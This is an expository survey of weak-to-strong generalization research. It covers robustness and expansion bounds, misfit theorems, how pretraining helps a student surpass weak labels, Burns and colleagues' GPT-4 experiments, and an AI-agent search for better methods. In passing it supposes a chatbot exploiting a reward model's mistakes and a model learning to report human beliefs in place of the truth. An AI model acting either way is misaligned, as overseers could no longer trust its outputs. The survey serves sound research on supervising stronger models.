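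The proof starts from the examples where the student and the weak label are both right and the student is robust. By expansion, these examples have neighbours among the mislabelled ones. The student gives those neighbours the same answer, which is right because all the examples belong to the same class. Corrections therefore make up a certain share of the disagreement between the student and its labels, which leaves less of it for new mistakes. The theorem requires α to be below one half and the student to fit its labels reasonably well.

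If the mislabelled examples had no correctly labelled neighbours, *c* would be zero and nothing would stop a robust student from copying the errors.

### Reaching examples that have no label

The theorem on coverage expansion applies the same idea to unlabelled examples. When a robust student is wrong about an unlabelled review, it is also wrong about that review's neighbours. Some of these neighbours have correct weak labels, so the student disagrees with those labels. If the student is right about the review, it is also right about any mislabelled neighbours and disagrees with their weak labels.

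Let *u* be the share of a class's unlabelled examples on which the student is wrong. If the unlabelled examples expand to both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones at rate *c*, then a fully robust student's disagreement with its labels is at least *c* × *u* × (1 − α) + *c* × (1 − *u*) × α. Solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ (disagreement − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α))

The full theorem can't guarantee an error below the threshold *q*, and it adds a term for examples on which the student isn't robust. With *c* = 1, α = 0.11 and a disagreement of 0.12, *u* is at most 0.013, because a student that was wrong about many unlabelled examples could not have fitted its labels so well.

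The case *c* = 1 reproduces a 1998 result on co-training by Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell. In their setting, each example has two parts, and the rule uses only one while the student uses only the other. If the parts are independent given the true label, the rule's errors look random to the student even though a fixed rule produces them. Snorkel's X-ray task is similar, since the rules used the radiologist's report and the student used only the image. The independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly there, because an abnormality that is hard to see could mislead both the radiologist and the student.

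### Testing the theory on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on the IMDb dataset, which has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews; half of each set is positive. Their rule labels a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appears more often in it, and abstains on 94% of reviews. They left SentenceBERT unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its vectors, repeating the training five times on different subsets of the reviews the rule had labeled. They used held-out weak labels, not clean ones, to decide when to stop training.

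To measure expansion, Lang and colleagues needed neighbours from different groups. A paraphrasing model first rewrote a review without either of the two words, which gave an unlabelled neighbour. For mislabelled reviews, GPT-4 then rewrote the result to include the word that triggers the correct label. They used a classifier trained on clean labels to check that the true class had not changed. They then calculated the expansion for each of the five trained students and kept the lowest value, which was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The method is a heuristic, because a student outside these five could give a lower value.

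| Test reviews | Share of all reviews | Rule's error | Student's error, worst run | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, covered | 4% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Positive, covered | 2% | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Negative, uncovered | 46% | – | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Positive, uncovered | 48% | – | 0.29 | 0.33 |

On covered negative reviews, the student's error was 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the rule. (The average over the five runs was 0.045, so one of the two published figures must be slightly off.) On covered positive reviews, the student did not reliably improve on the rule. Its average error was 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the rule, but in the worst run it made more new mistakes than corrections, and its error rose to 0.35. The theory's bound is consistent with this difference, since it is below the rule's error for negative reviews and above it for positive ones. But the test was small,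 with one dataset and one pair of keywords.

The results on uncovered reviews matter more for overall accuracy, because those reviews make up 94% of the data. The student classified at least 84% of the negative ones and 71% of the positive ones correctly, although it had trained only on reviews containing one of the two words.

The bounds in the table come from tighter versions of the theorems, which Lang and colleagues prove in an appendix. With the same measurements, the main text's pseudolabel correction theorem gives a bound of 0.09 for covered negative reviews, which is looser than 0.05 but still below the rule's 0.11. For covered positive reviews, it gives 0.37, as before.

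More seriously, the calculations leave out the term for examples on which the student isn't robust, so the figures aren't true guarantees. Including that term would raise all four figures. The tighter bound for covered negative reviews would stay below 0.11 as long as the student was non-robust on no more than about a quarter of those reviews.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) describes a system that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. Its student also had a lower error than its weak labels. The pseudolabel correction bound was 0.32 and the actual error was 0.17, so the bound held but was loose.

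### Learning as a projection

A second explanation doesn't involve neighbours at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student that predicts a number, such as a film's star rating, and measure error as the average squared difference. They prove that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

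err(supervisor, truth) − err(student, truth) ≥ err(student, supervisor)

They call the right-hand side the *misfit*. It has a practical attraction, because we can calculate it without knowing any true answers.

The proof treats every possible prediction function as a point in a space where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. Let *g* be the supervisor and *f* the truth. The functions that the student can learn form a set *V*, which the theorem assumes to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This holds, for example, when we keep a model's representation fixed and train only a final linear layer. The theorem also assumes that *f* is in *V*, but *g* usually lies outside it.

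Training on the supervisor's labels finds the point *s* in *V* that is closest to *g*, which is called the projection of *g* onto *V*. Now imagine taking a small step from *s* towards the truth. Convexity keeps us inside *V*, so the step can't bring us closer to *g*, because *s* is already the closest point. In symbols, a step of size *t* changes the squared distance to *g* by

−2*t*⟨*g* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩ + *t*²‖*f* − *s*‖²

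For very small *t* the first term dominates, so this can only avoid being negative if the inner product ⟨*g* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩ is zero or less. The angle at *s* between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two, as in Pythagoras' theorem:

‖*g* − *f*‖² ≥ ‖*g* − *s*‖² + ‖*s* − *f*‖²

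Moving the last term to the left gives the result.

For example, suppose a supervisor's star ratings contain two unrelated errors. It overrates long reviews, which adds 0.09 to its mean squared error, and its ratings vary with reviewers' usernames, which adds 0.16. The student's features include length but nothing related to usernames, so it learns the first error but not the second. Its error is 0.09, compared with the supervisor's 0.25, and the improvement of 0.16 equals the misfit.

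Charikar and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data and on three datasets of molecular properties. For the molecules, the student was a 12-layer pretrained model, and the supervisors were much smaller models that had been pretrained briefly. On their plots, the gain follows the misfit closely. The match is less exact in the detailed figures for one dataset, on how readily molecules dissolve in fats. With each of the eight supervisors, the student's error was higher than the theorem allows, by between 0.04 and 0.17 on errors of just over 1. A second theorem allows for such gaps by adding error terms for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the truth.

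### When disagreement is not improvement

Those error terms can matter a lot, because disagreement is a good sign only when the student is right. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in their synthetic experiments, so that the model with the better representation supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. With much less data for learning representations, an eight-layer network learned a worse representation than a two-layer network, so the larger model did not always have the better one.

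*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gain over the supervisor when the student projects onto a linear space. The gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, minus the part of the truth that it can't represent. If the true star ratings in the example above had a component of size 0.20 that the student's features couldn't express, the gain would be 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, and the student would be worse than its supervisor.

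They also construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors and students, which differ only in the truth. For one of the supervisors, the misfit is 1 in both situations, and the student leaves out the same component of the supervisor's labels. This component is an error in the first situation, where the gain is 3, and correct in the second, where the gain is −1. No amount of unlabelled data can show which situation we are in.

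The misfit theorem therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. To explain why a model might have a good enough representation for this, we have to look at pretraining.

The theorem also concerns only the average squared error of numerical predictions, not the share of examples classified wrongly. It therefore doesn't apply to the covered positive film reviews, where the SentenceBERT student disagreed with up to 29% of its labels without reliably improving on them.

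*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which depends on the probability a model gives to each class. The paper still assumes that the student can represent the truth. Because ordinary classifiers don't form a convex set, it uses a weighted average of many classifiers as the student. Standard training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the weak labels to the student. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it depends on the order in which they are compared. The paper's guarantee requires training with the opposite order. In the experiments, averages of 100 classifiers trained this way improved by about as much as the theorem predicts, but the theorem does not cover a classifier trained in the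 standard way.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops both the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Its bound has an extra term that can cancel the gain. Convexity would prevent this by keeping the term from being positive.

Lang and colleagues' explanation requires correctly labeled examples similar to the mislabeled ones, and a student that treats similar examples alike. Charikar and colleagues' explanation requires a student that can express the truth but not all of the supervisor's errors. In both, the student becomes more accurate than its labels because some of the wrong labels are hard for it to fit.

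### When a perfect fit leaves no gain

A student that agrees with its supervisor on every possible example has the same accuracy. But a student can fit all its *training* labels and still disagree with the supervisor on other examples. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) works out when this disagreement makes the student more accurate.

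The first case is linear regression with *p* input dimensions. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on *m* new inputs. Both are the same kind of model and fit their training data perfectly. If *m* is at least *p*, the supervisor's predictions determine all *p* of the student's coefficients, so the student reproduces the supervisor exactly and is no more accurate.

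When the student has fewer labels (*m*) than dimensions (*p*), infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the labels perfectly, and the student uses the set with the smallest norm. This keeps only the part of the supervisor's coefficients that lies in the *m* directions spanned by the student's training inputs. The rest, which contains both signal and error, is lost, and the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor if it loses more error than signal. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, it loses both in the same proportion and can't improve. If they vary much more in some directions than in others, the student tends to keep the high-variance directions and can become more accurate than the supervisor. Depending on how quickly the variance falls off, this happens when *p* is very large and *m* is either any fixed fraction of *p* or a fraction above some minimum.

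Giving the student more capacity doesn't remove the problem. In a second model, the student has more features than its supervisor, but it again becomes an exact copy of the supervisor once its features and its weak labels each outnumber the input dimensions. More weak labels can therefore make a student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi note a similar pattern in a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), where additional labels beyond a certain point reduced the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much larger than the supervisor.

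Stopping training early can also keep a student from absorbing its supervisor's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses this for two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. For certain simple targets, if training stops at the right time, the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth can cut the student's to about a hundredth. This matches a lower limit that Medvedev and colleagues derived in 2025, so no faster rate is possible in this setting. At other stopping times, the improvement is smaller or absent.

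## What does pretraining contribute?

A student can correct its labels only if the right answers are easier for it to fit than the supervisor's errors. For a language model, that depends largely on what it learned in pretraining. When such a student outperforms its supervisor, it may have learned the task from the weak labels, or it may only have learned which of its existing abilities to use. The difference matters for latent knowledge because overseers who don't know the answers can't teach them, and can only hope to elicit them from the model.

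### Telling elicitation from teaching

Accuracy before and after fine-tuning doesn't show what pretraining contributed. A model that has never learned to multiply and a model that can multiply but misreads the instructions may both score zero before fine-tuning and 90% after it. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much information a model has to absorb from the labels during fine-tuning.

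Their measure, excess description length (EDL), starts from the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example. In bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A coin-toss guess costs 1 bit, and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. EDL adds up these losses over *n* training examples and subtracts what the finished model would pay on *n* new ones:

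EDL = (sum of losses before each update) − *n* × (final loss on new examples)

Suppose two models start at a loss of 1 bit per example and end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.2 after ten examples and stays there, so its EDL is 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 0.6 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 400 bits. The slower model took fifty times as much information from the labels to reach the same loss.

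A model may need very little information when it only has to choose between things it can already do. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows which kind of answer the user wants. The EDL *per example* therefore falls steadily as the dataset grows in elicitation, but it may rise at first in teaching, because a model learning a task with many separate parts only starts to generalize once it has seen most of them.

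*Bits That Count*, a companion paper from 2026, reports that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough to reach a large fraction of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues describe two controls from these experiments. Shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero, as expected when there is nothing to learn. Teaching a model a relevant skill in advance, such as multiplication written with operators, changed a later task from teaching to elicitation and cut the information it required by a factor of 10 to 100. The second result is good evidence that EDL tracks prior knowledge, because the experimenters changed what the model knew but not the task.

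*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred 32-bit numbers hold at most 3,200 bits, which is very little for encoding a new skill. However, part of such a gap may come from the format of the answers, which models learn quickly, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

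Neither test applies directly to weak labels. A student that learns its supervisor's errors also gets better at predicting new weak labels, so an EDL computed on weak labels would count those errors as useful information.

### Having a feature and preferring it

A more direct approach is to keep the weak labels fixed and vary the pretraining. An early experiment of this kind used models from *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which studied when a model *uses* the features it has.

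"Learning Which Features Matter" (Warstadt et al., 2020) compares versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the public RoBERTa-base, whose training text it estimates at about 30 billion words. It then fine-tunes each model to classify sentences, using labels that fit both a grammatical rule, such as "the main verb ends in -ing", and a superficial one, such as "the sentence contains *the*". The two rules give opposite answers on the test sentences.

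When only a grammatical rule fitted the labels, most of the models could learn it, though two of the four grammatical features were too hard for models pretrained on less than 100 million words. When a grammatical rule and a superficial one both fitted the training labels, every model except RoBERTa-base tended to follow the superficial rule. RoBERTa-base often did too, but it usually followed the grammatical rule when the superficial one was the presence of the word "the".

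Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training sentences with ones that contradicted the superficial rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to grammar when these counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million words never switched completely. Models therefore learn to represent a feature long before they learn to prefer it, and models with a stronger preference need fewer counterexamples.

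This choice is harder for a student trained on labels from keyword rules, because those superficial rules produced the labels and so fit them better than the truth does.

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how pretraining affects that choice. They fine-tuned the models pretrained on 1 million and 10 million words, along with RoBERTa-base, on the same weak labels from *WRENCH*. During training, they compared each model's predictions with both the clean and the weak labels of the test set.

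The two models with little pretraining fitted the weak labels faster than the clean ones and struggled to become more accurate than the weak labels at any point. Early in training, RoBERTa-base agreed with the clean labels more than with the weak labels, although it was training only on the weak ones. With further training, it drifted towards the weak labels and their errors.

This is why it matters when training stops. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in much larger models. On language tasks, stopping at the best point according to clean labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, while stopping at the best point according to weak labels raised it by only about 5. Finding the right stopping point therefore takes some clean labels.

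The RoBERTa comparison has some confounds. The model pretrained on 1 million words also has fewer parameters than the other two. The 10-million-word model has the same architecture as RoBERTa-base, so comparing those two is fairer. But RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on more varied text, which included news and web pages as well as Wikipedia and books. All three models are tiny by present standards. Still, the weak labels were identical, so they can't explain why only one of the models went beyond them.

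### Making a concept easier to read

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work best when the concept we want is *salient* to the student. One way to measure salience is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of a frozen model. If the probe does well, the model represents the concept in a form that is easy to read.

On a set of language tasks, probes trained on clean labels were right 72% of the time, while fine-tuning the whole model on clean labels gave 82%. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training a probe on clean ones, the probe reached 78%, clearly beating the weakly trained model's own predictions. Weak training had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even while it taught the model to output some wrong ones. Fine-tuning could have built part of the concept, so the result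 doesn't show that pretraining had already supplied all of it.

Prompting gives clearer evidence of elicitation because it leaves the parameters unchanged. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models came close to their fine-tuned accuracy on many of the seven tasks tested. Five examples can hardly teach a model commonsense reasoning, so most of the ability must come from pretraining.

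Burns and colleagues also trained the student on unlabeled text before giving it the weak labels. The task was to predict which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, and the student first learned to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, without seeing which ones people had chosen. This raised the PGR by roughly 10–20%, even measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the text itself may have helped the student.

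### Finding a direction in a known subspace

In Awano and Suzuki's model, pretraining has already found an *s*-dimensional subspace of the *d*-dimensional input space, and weak labels locate a task's direction within it. The student has a separate group of neurons for each task, and the neurons for the target task start out pointing in random directions within that subspace.

A neuron's alignment is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one, so 1 means the directions match and 0 means they are perpendicular. A random direction in *s* dimensions typically has an alignment of about 1/√*s*, which is 0.1 when *s* = 100. Each training step on the supervisor's outputs multiplies the alignment by slightly more than 1 on average, so it grows exponentially until it is close to 1. An occasional input from outside the subspace can push the neurons away from the correct direction.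 The proof uses small steps to limit the effect of such inputs, which is why it needs about *s*^1.5 examples instead of about *s*.

The result rests on several strong assumptions:

- The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution concentrated on the task's subspace. Awano and Suzuki justify this by having the student generate its own inputs, using what it learned in pretraining.
- The supervisor already specializes in the task, and all its neurons point almost exactly in the correct direction.
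- The target function is symmetric around zero, and the algorithm applies a particular nonlinear transformation to the supervisor's outputs.
- Training changes only the first layer. The analysis leaves out the second layer, which turns features into answers.

The assumption about the supervisor limits what the theorem shows about weak-to-strong generalization. The student's guaranteed alignment error is never of a smaller order than the supervisor's, so the theorem doesn't show that the student outperforms the supervisor on the target task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it both learns the task and keeps its other abilities, which the specialized supervisor never had.

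They prove that the features for other tasks survive weak training if those tasks have enough neurons relative to their weight in the overall score. Ordinary fine-tuning can instead overwrite features that resemble the target. In a simulation with *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, the student had one other task, whose direction had an alignment of 0.3 with the target's. After 10,000 steps of weak training, the target neurons that started reasonably aligned with the target had reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the other task's neurons kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had still not converged, and the other task's neurons had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target.

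The ordinary run drew its inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and left the labels untransformed, and either difference could matter. Without a run that used clean labels with the same inputs and transformation, the comparison can't show that weak labels are gentler than clean ones.

### A head start from pretraining

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask what happens when a student has no pretraining. In their model, the student has to find a single direction, *v*. Pretraining uses principal component analysis on unlabelled data to find the direction along which the inputs vary most, which helps if that direction is close to *v*.

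Without pretraining, the student starts with an alignment of about 1/√*d*. Yao and colleagues consider hard targets, which have no simple linear or quadratic trend, and a number of examples proportional to *d*. They adapt an earlier result to show that the student then makes no real progress as *d* grows, even if every label is clean.

Pretraining can place the student in an "effective region" around *v*, where the following inequality holds for the student's direction *w*:

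⟨gradient of the weak loss at *w*, *w* − *v*⟩ ≥ μ‖*w* − *v*‖² − φ‖*w* − *v*‖

Here μ describes how steeply the true loss curves around *v*, and φ bounds how far the supervisor's errors can distort the gradient. If the student's distance from *v* is more than φ/μ, the right-hand side is positive, and a small step down the gradient brings the student closer to the truth even though some labels are wrong. When the student is closer than that, the supervisor's errors can make the step move it away from the truth. The theorem shows that the student's expected squared distance from *v* is at most a weighted average of its initial bound and a floor, with the weight shifting towards the floor as training continues. The floor is 2φ²/μ² plus a term that depends on the step size.

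The theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth, not its lead over the supervisor, so it is narrower than Yao and colleagues' description of pretraining as an essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong generalization. In this model the supervisor has the same form as the student, so the weak loss is lowest, and its gradient zero, at the supervisor's direction. If the supervisor lies in the effective region, the inequality then bounds the supervisor's squared distance from the truth by φ²/μ², which is at most half the student's floor. If the supervisor lies outside the region, the student is already closer to the truth before it trains on weak labels. The theorem therefore explains how a student can keep an advantage from pretraining, but it doesn't prove that weak labels add to that advantage.

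In simulations, students whose initial alignment with the truth was 0.7 or more soon had a lower error than the supervisor, but their error then slowly rose back towards the supervisor's. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. A simple calculation suggests why stopping training early can help. Suppose the pretrained direction and the supervisor's direction each have an alignment of 0.8 with the truth, and their errors are unrelated. The direction halfway between them has an alignment of 0.88. A student that moves from one to the other therefore passes closer to the truth than either, much as RoBERTa-base did before it drifted towards its weak labels.

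Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. For each checkpoint, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier, the student, on labels from a smaller supervisor model, such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. The tasks were to judge which replies were more helpful or more harmless. Students using the earliest checkpoints, such as Pythia's first 15, were no more accurate than the supervisor. With later checkpoints, student accuracy rose above the supervisor's and eventually levelled off, with some fluctuation.

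This is a much finer test of pretraining than the three RoBERTa models allowed, and it keeps the architecture fixed. But a model that has barely begun pretraining would probably do badly with clean labels too, so its failure to beat the supervisor could mean either that it copied the supervisor's errors or that it couldn't learn the task.

Across Pythia checkpoints on the harmlessness task, linear probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy (*R*² ≈ 0.90) and predicted it better than pretraining loss did. Some of this correlation is expected because the student is also a linear classifier on the same frozen activations and differs from the probe mainly in the labels it is trained on.

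In principle, a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining. Yao and colleagues acknowledge several theoretical papers in which students do so from a random start, for example through early stopping in random-feature networks. They claim that large language models depend on pretraining to do this in practice, and the checkpoint results support that claim for these two kinds of judgement.

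### Is the elicited feature the truth?

The experiments fit the idea that weak labels point a student to features it already has, but a feature can be relevant to a task without representing the truth. In Awano and Suzuki's theorem, the student learns whatever direction the supervisor specializes in. If that direction represented "what a person would believe" instead of "what is true", and pretraining had found a subspace containing it, the same proof would show that the student learns to report human beliefs. In Yao and colleagues' analysis, the student approaches the truth because they assume that pretraining starts it nearby.

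EDL can't settle the matter either. Donoway and colleagues stress that it measures improvement in prediction, not knowledge or understanding. Eight bits might be enough to select either a direct translator or a human simulator.

In most of these experiments, truth and informed human opinion also coincide. The clean labels for helpfulness record which replies people preferred, so even a perfect student would only be predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues point out that pretraining text probably contains many of their tasks in some form, along with people's correct answers. As a check, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise vision models that had learned from images without any class labels. The students did much better than AlexNet, so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. But this experiment doesn't separate truth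 from human opinion either, because people can easily check what a photograph shows.

Human errors may also be easier to copy than the errors in these experiments. Good pretraining does little to favor a crude keyword rule, but a model trained on human writing may represent human misconceptions very well. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may therefore imitate their overseers more easily than today's students imitate smaller models.

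Warstadt and colleagues' design suggests a better test. Experimenters could train a student on labels that fit both "this is true" and "people would believe this", and then test it on questions where the two give different labels. They can only do this for questions they know the answers to, and the student might instead learn some other feature that is more salient than truth or human belief.

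## How much can weak labels recover from a stronger language model?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used small language models to supervise larger ones. The larger models recovered between almost none and nearly all of the performance gap, depending on the task, the sizes of the two models and the training method.

### Small models supervising GPT-4

The models were all from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave them three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, each turned into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, models had to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, they had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This task is the closest of the three to aligning real systems,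 because developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps; often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 |

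Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less in chess.

The reward-modelling result is the most discouraging, because it was poor even when supervisor and student were close in size. The best figures, between 0.3 and 0.4, came from combining extra training on the text of the replies with the use of clean labels to decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They leave open why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks.

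More hopefully, larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. But as in the synthetic experiments, how much students copy depends largely on how easy the mistakes are to learn. When Burns and colleagues put the same number of wrong labels on the longest prompts, students soon learned the pattern.

### The confidence loss

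Ordinary training rewards a student only for matching the weak labels. Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which also reinforces the student's own answers, even where they contradict the labels. In effect, the student trains on a blend of the two:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer

The weak label is a probability. The method rounds the student's answer to 0 or 1, choosing the cut-off so that half of each batch rounds to each value. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

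Suppose the supervisor gives a review an 80% chance of being positive, but the student predicts that it is negative. At the start of training, the target is 0.8. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the student trains towards "negative". No weak label can then move the target to the other side of 0.5. The weak labels can outweigh the student's prediction only early in training, when they indicate which task the student should perform.

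With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On some datasets, students' predictions matched the clean labels more often than the weak labels they had trained on. But for smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. This makes sense, because it reinforces a student's wrong answers as much as its right ones, so it works only if the student is already good at the task.

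Several other ideas did little in preliminary tests. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were. A loss function designed for noisy labels didn't help, nor did penalizing students for answering paraphrases of the same input differently. The second failure is a little surprising, since Lang and colleagues' theory predicts that treating paraphrases alike helps a student correct its labels. But Burns and colleagues tried the penalty on only a few datasets and did not tune it fully.

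EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average advantage was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135). This is consistent with the earlier result, because Burns and colleagues also found little benefit for models of roughly these sizes.

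### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

In chess, student models learned well from supervisors nearly their own size and badly from much smaller ones. Burns and colleagues therefore tried *bootstrapping*, in which the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next.

For example, suppose a supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles, and three successively larger models could solve 50%, 60% and 70% if they trained on clean labels. If each step recovers half of the gap between its supervisor and ceiling, the three students reach 45%, 52.5% and about 61%. The chain therefore recovers about 0.7 of the 30-point gap. Training the largest model directly on the original supervisor's labels, with a PGR of 0.1, would reach only 43%.

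Bootstrapping with two intermediate models clearly improved the chess results, especially for the largest students. It brought only small gains in early tests on language tasks and none in reward modelling. In those two settings, the PGR didn't fall as the gap between the models widened, so there was less to gain from adding intermediate models.

### How the experiments differ from human oversight

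Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models, and both could make their results too optimistic. The first is that future models may find human errors easier to copy. The second is that today's pretraining text probably contained answers to many of the tasks, while a superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in text, which could make it harder to elicit. The AlexNet experiment avoids this second problem, and the PGR was still 0.42 for one student and 0.58 for another.

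Burns and colleagues also mention that their experiments were simplified. Most of the tasks had a short list of possible answers, whereas overseers might have to judge a million lines of code. They also didn't use the weakly trained reward models to train a chatbot, which would have shown whether the chatbot could exploit the reward models' mistakes.

People may also be reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones. To study this, Burns and colleagues trained models on clean labels for easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on average, including on some puzzles harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. Correct answers on easy cases may therefore not be enough for the guards of the diamond, who can check only simple plans.

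### What the recovered gap leaves out

A high PGR can reflect what the student could do without the weak labels, because the formula measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy and doesn't include the student's accuracy before training. In chess, some students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives figures that show how large this effect can be. On five multiple-choice datasets, the supervisor, OLMo2-1B, averaged 43.1%. The student, OLMo2-13B, scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning, 74.7% after training on a random selection of weak labels, and 81.2% after training on clean labels. The PGR of the student trained on weak labels is (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 0.83, but the same formula gives 0.81 for the student before any fine-tuning.

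Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use the untrained student's score as the zero point for "recovery", which gives only 12% for the random selection. Their method raised recovery to 96%. It trains a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, which of the supervisor's labels are correct, and keeps only those rated most likely to be correct. Training that network requires clean labels, though they can come from a different dataset.

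PGR is also unstable in practice when the gap is small. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. One student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5% on the dataset it was trained on. On another dataset about harmlessness, it was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor.

Le and colleagues suspect that weak training shifts a student's representations towards quirks of the training dataset. They added a penalty for moving far from the pretrained representations, which gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with the penalty, one student was 0.33 points better than its supervisor on the dataset it was trained on but 2.61 points worse on another.

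### A search by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., published by Anthropic in April 2026) used AI agents to look for better training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was again to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and the test data came from both the training datasets and unfamiliar ones. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

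Nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. In five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, they reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline.

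Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail.

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search with evolution | Gives more weight to labels that agree with a probe trained without labels | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Corrects labels using the student's own judgement | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half that best fit the student's internal representations | 0.75 |
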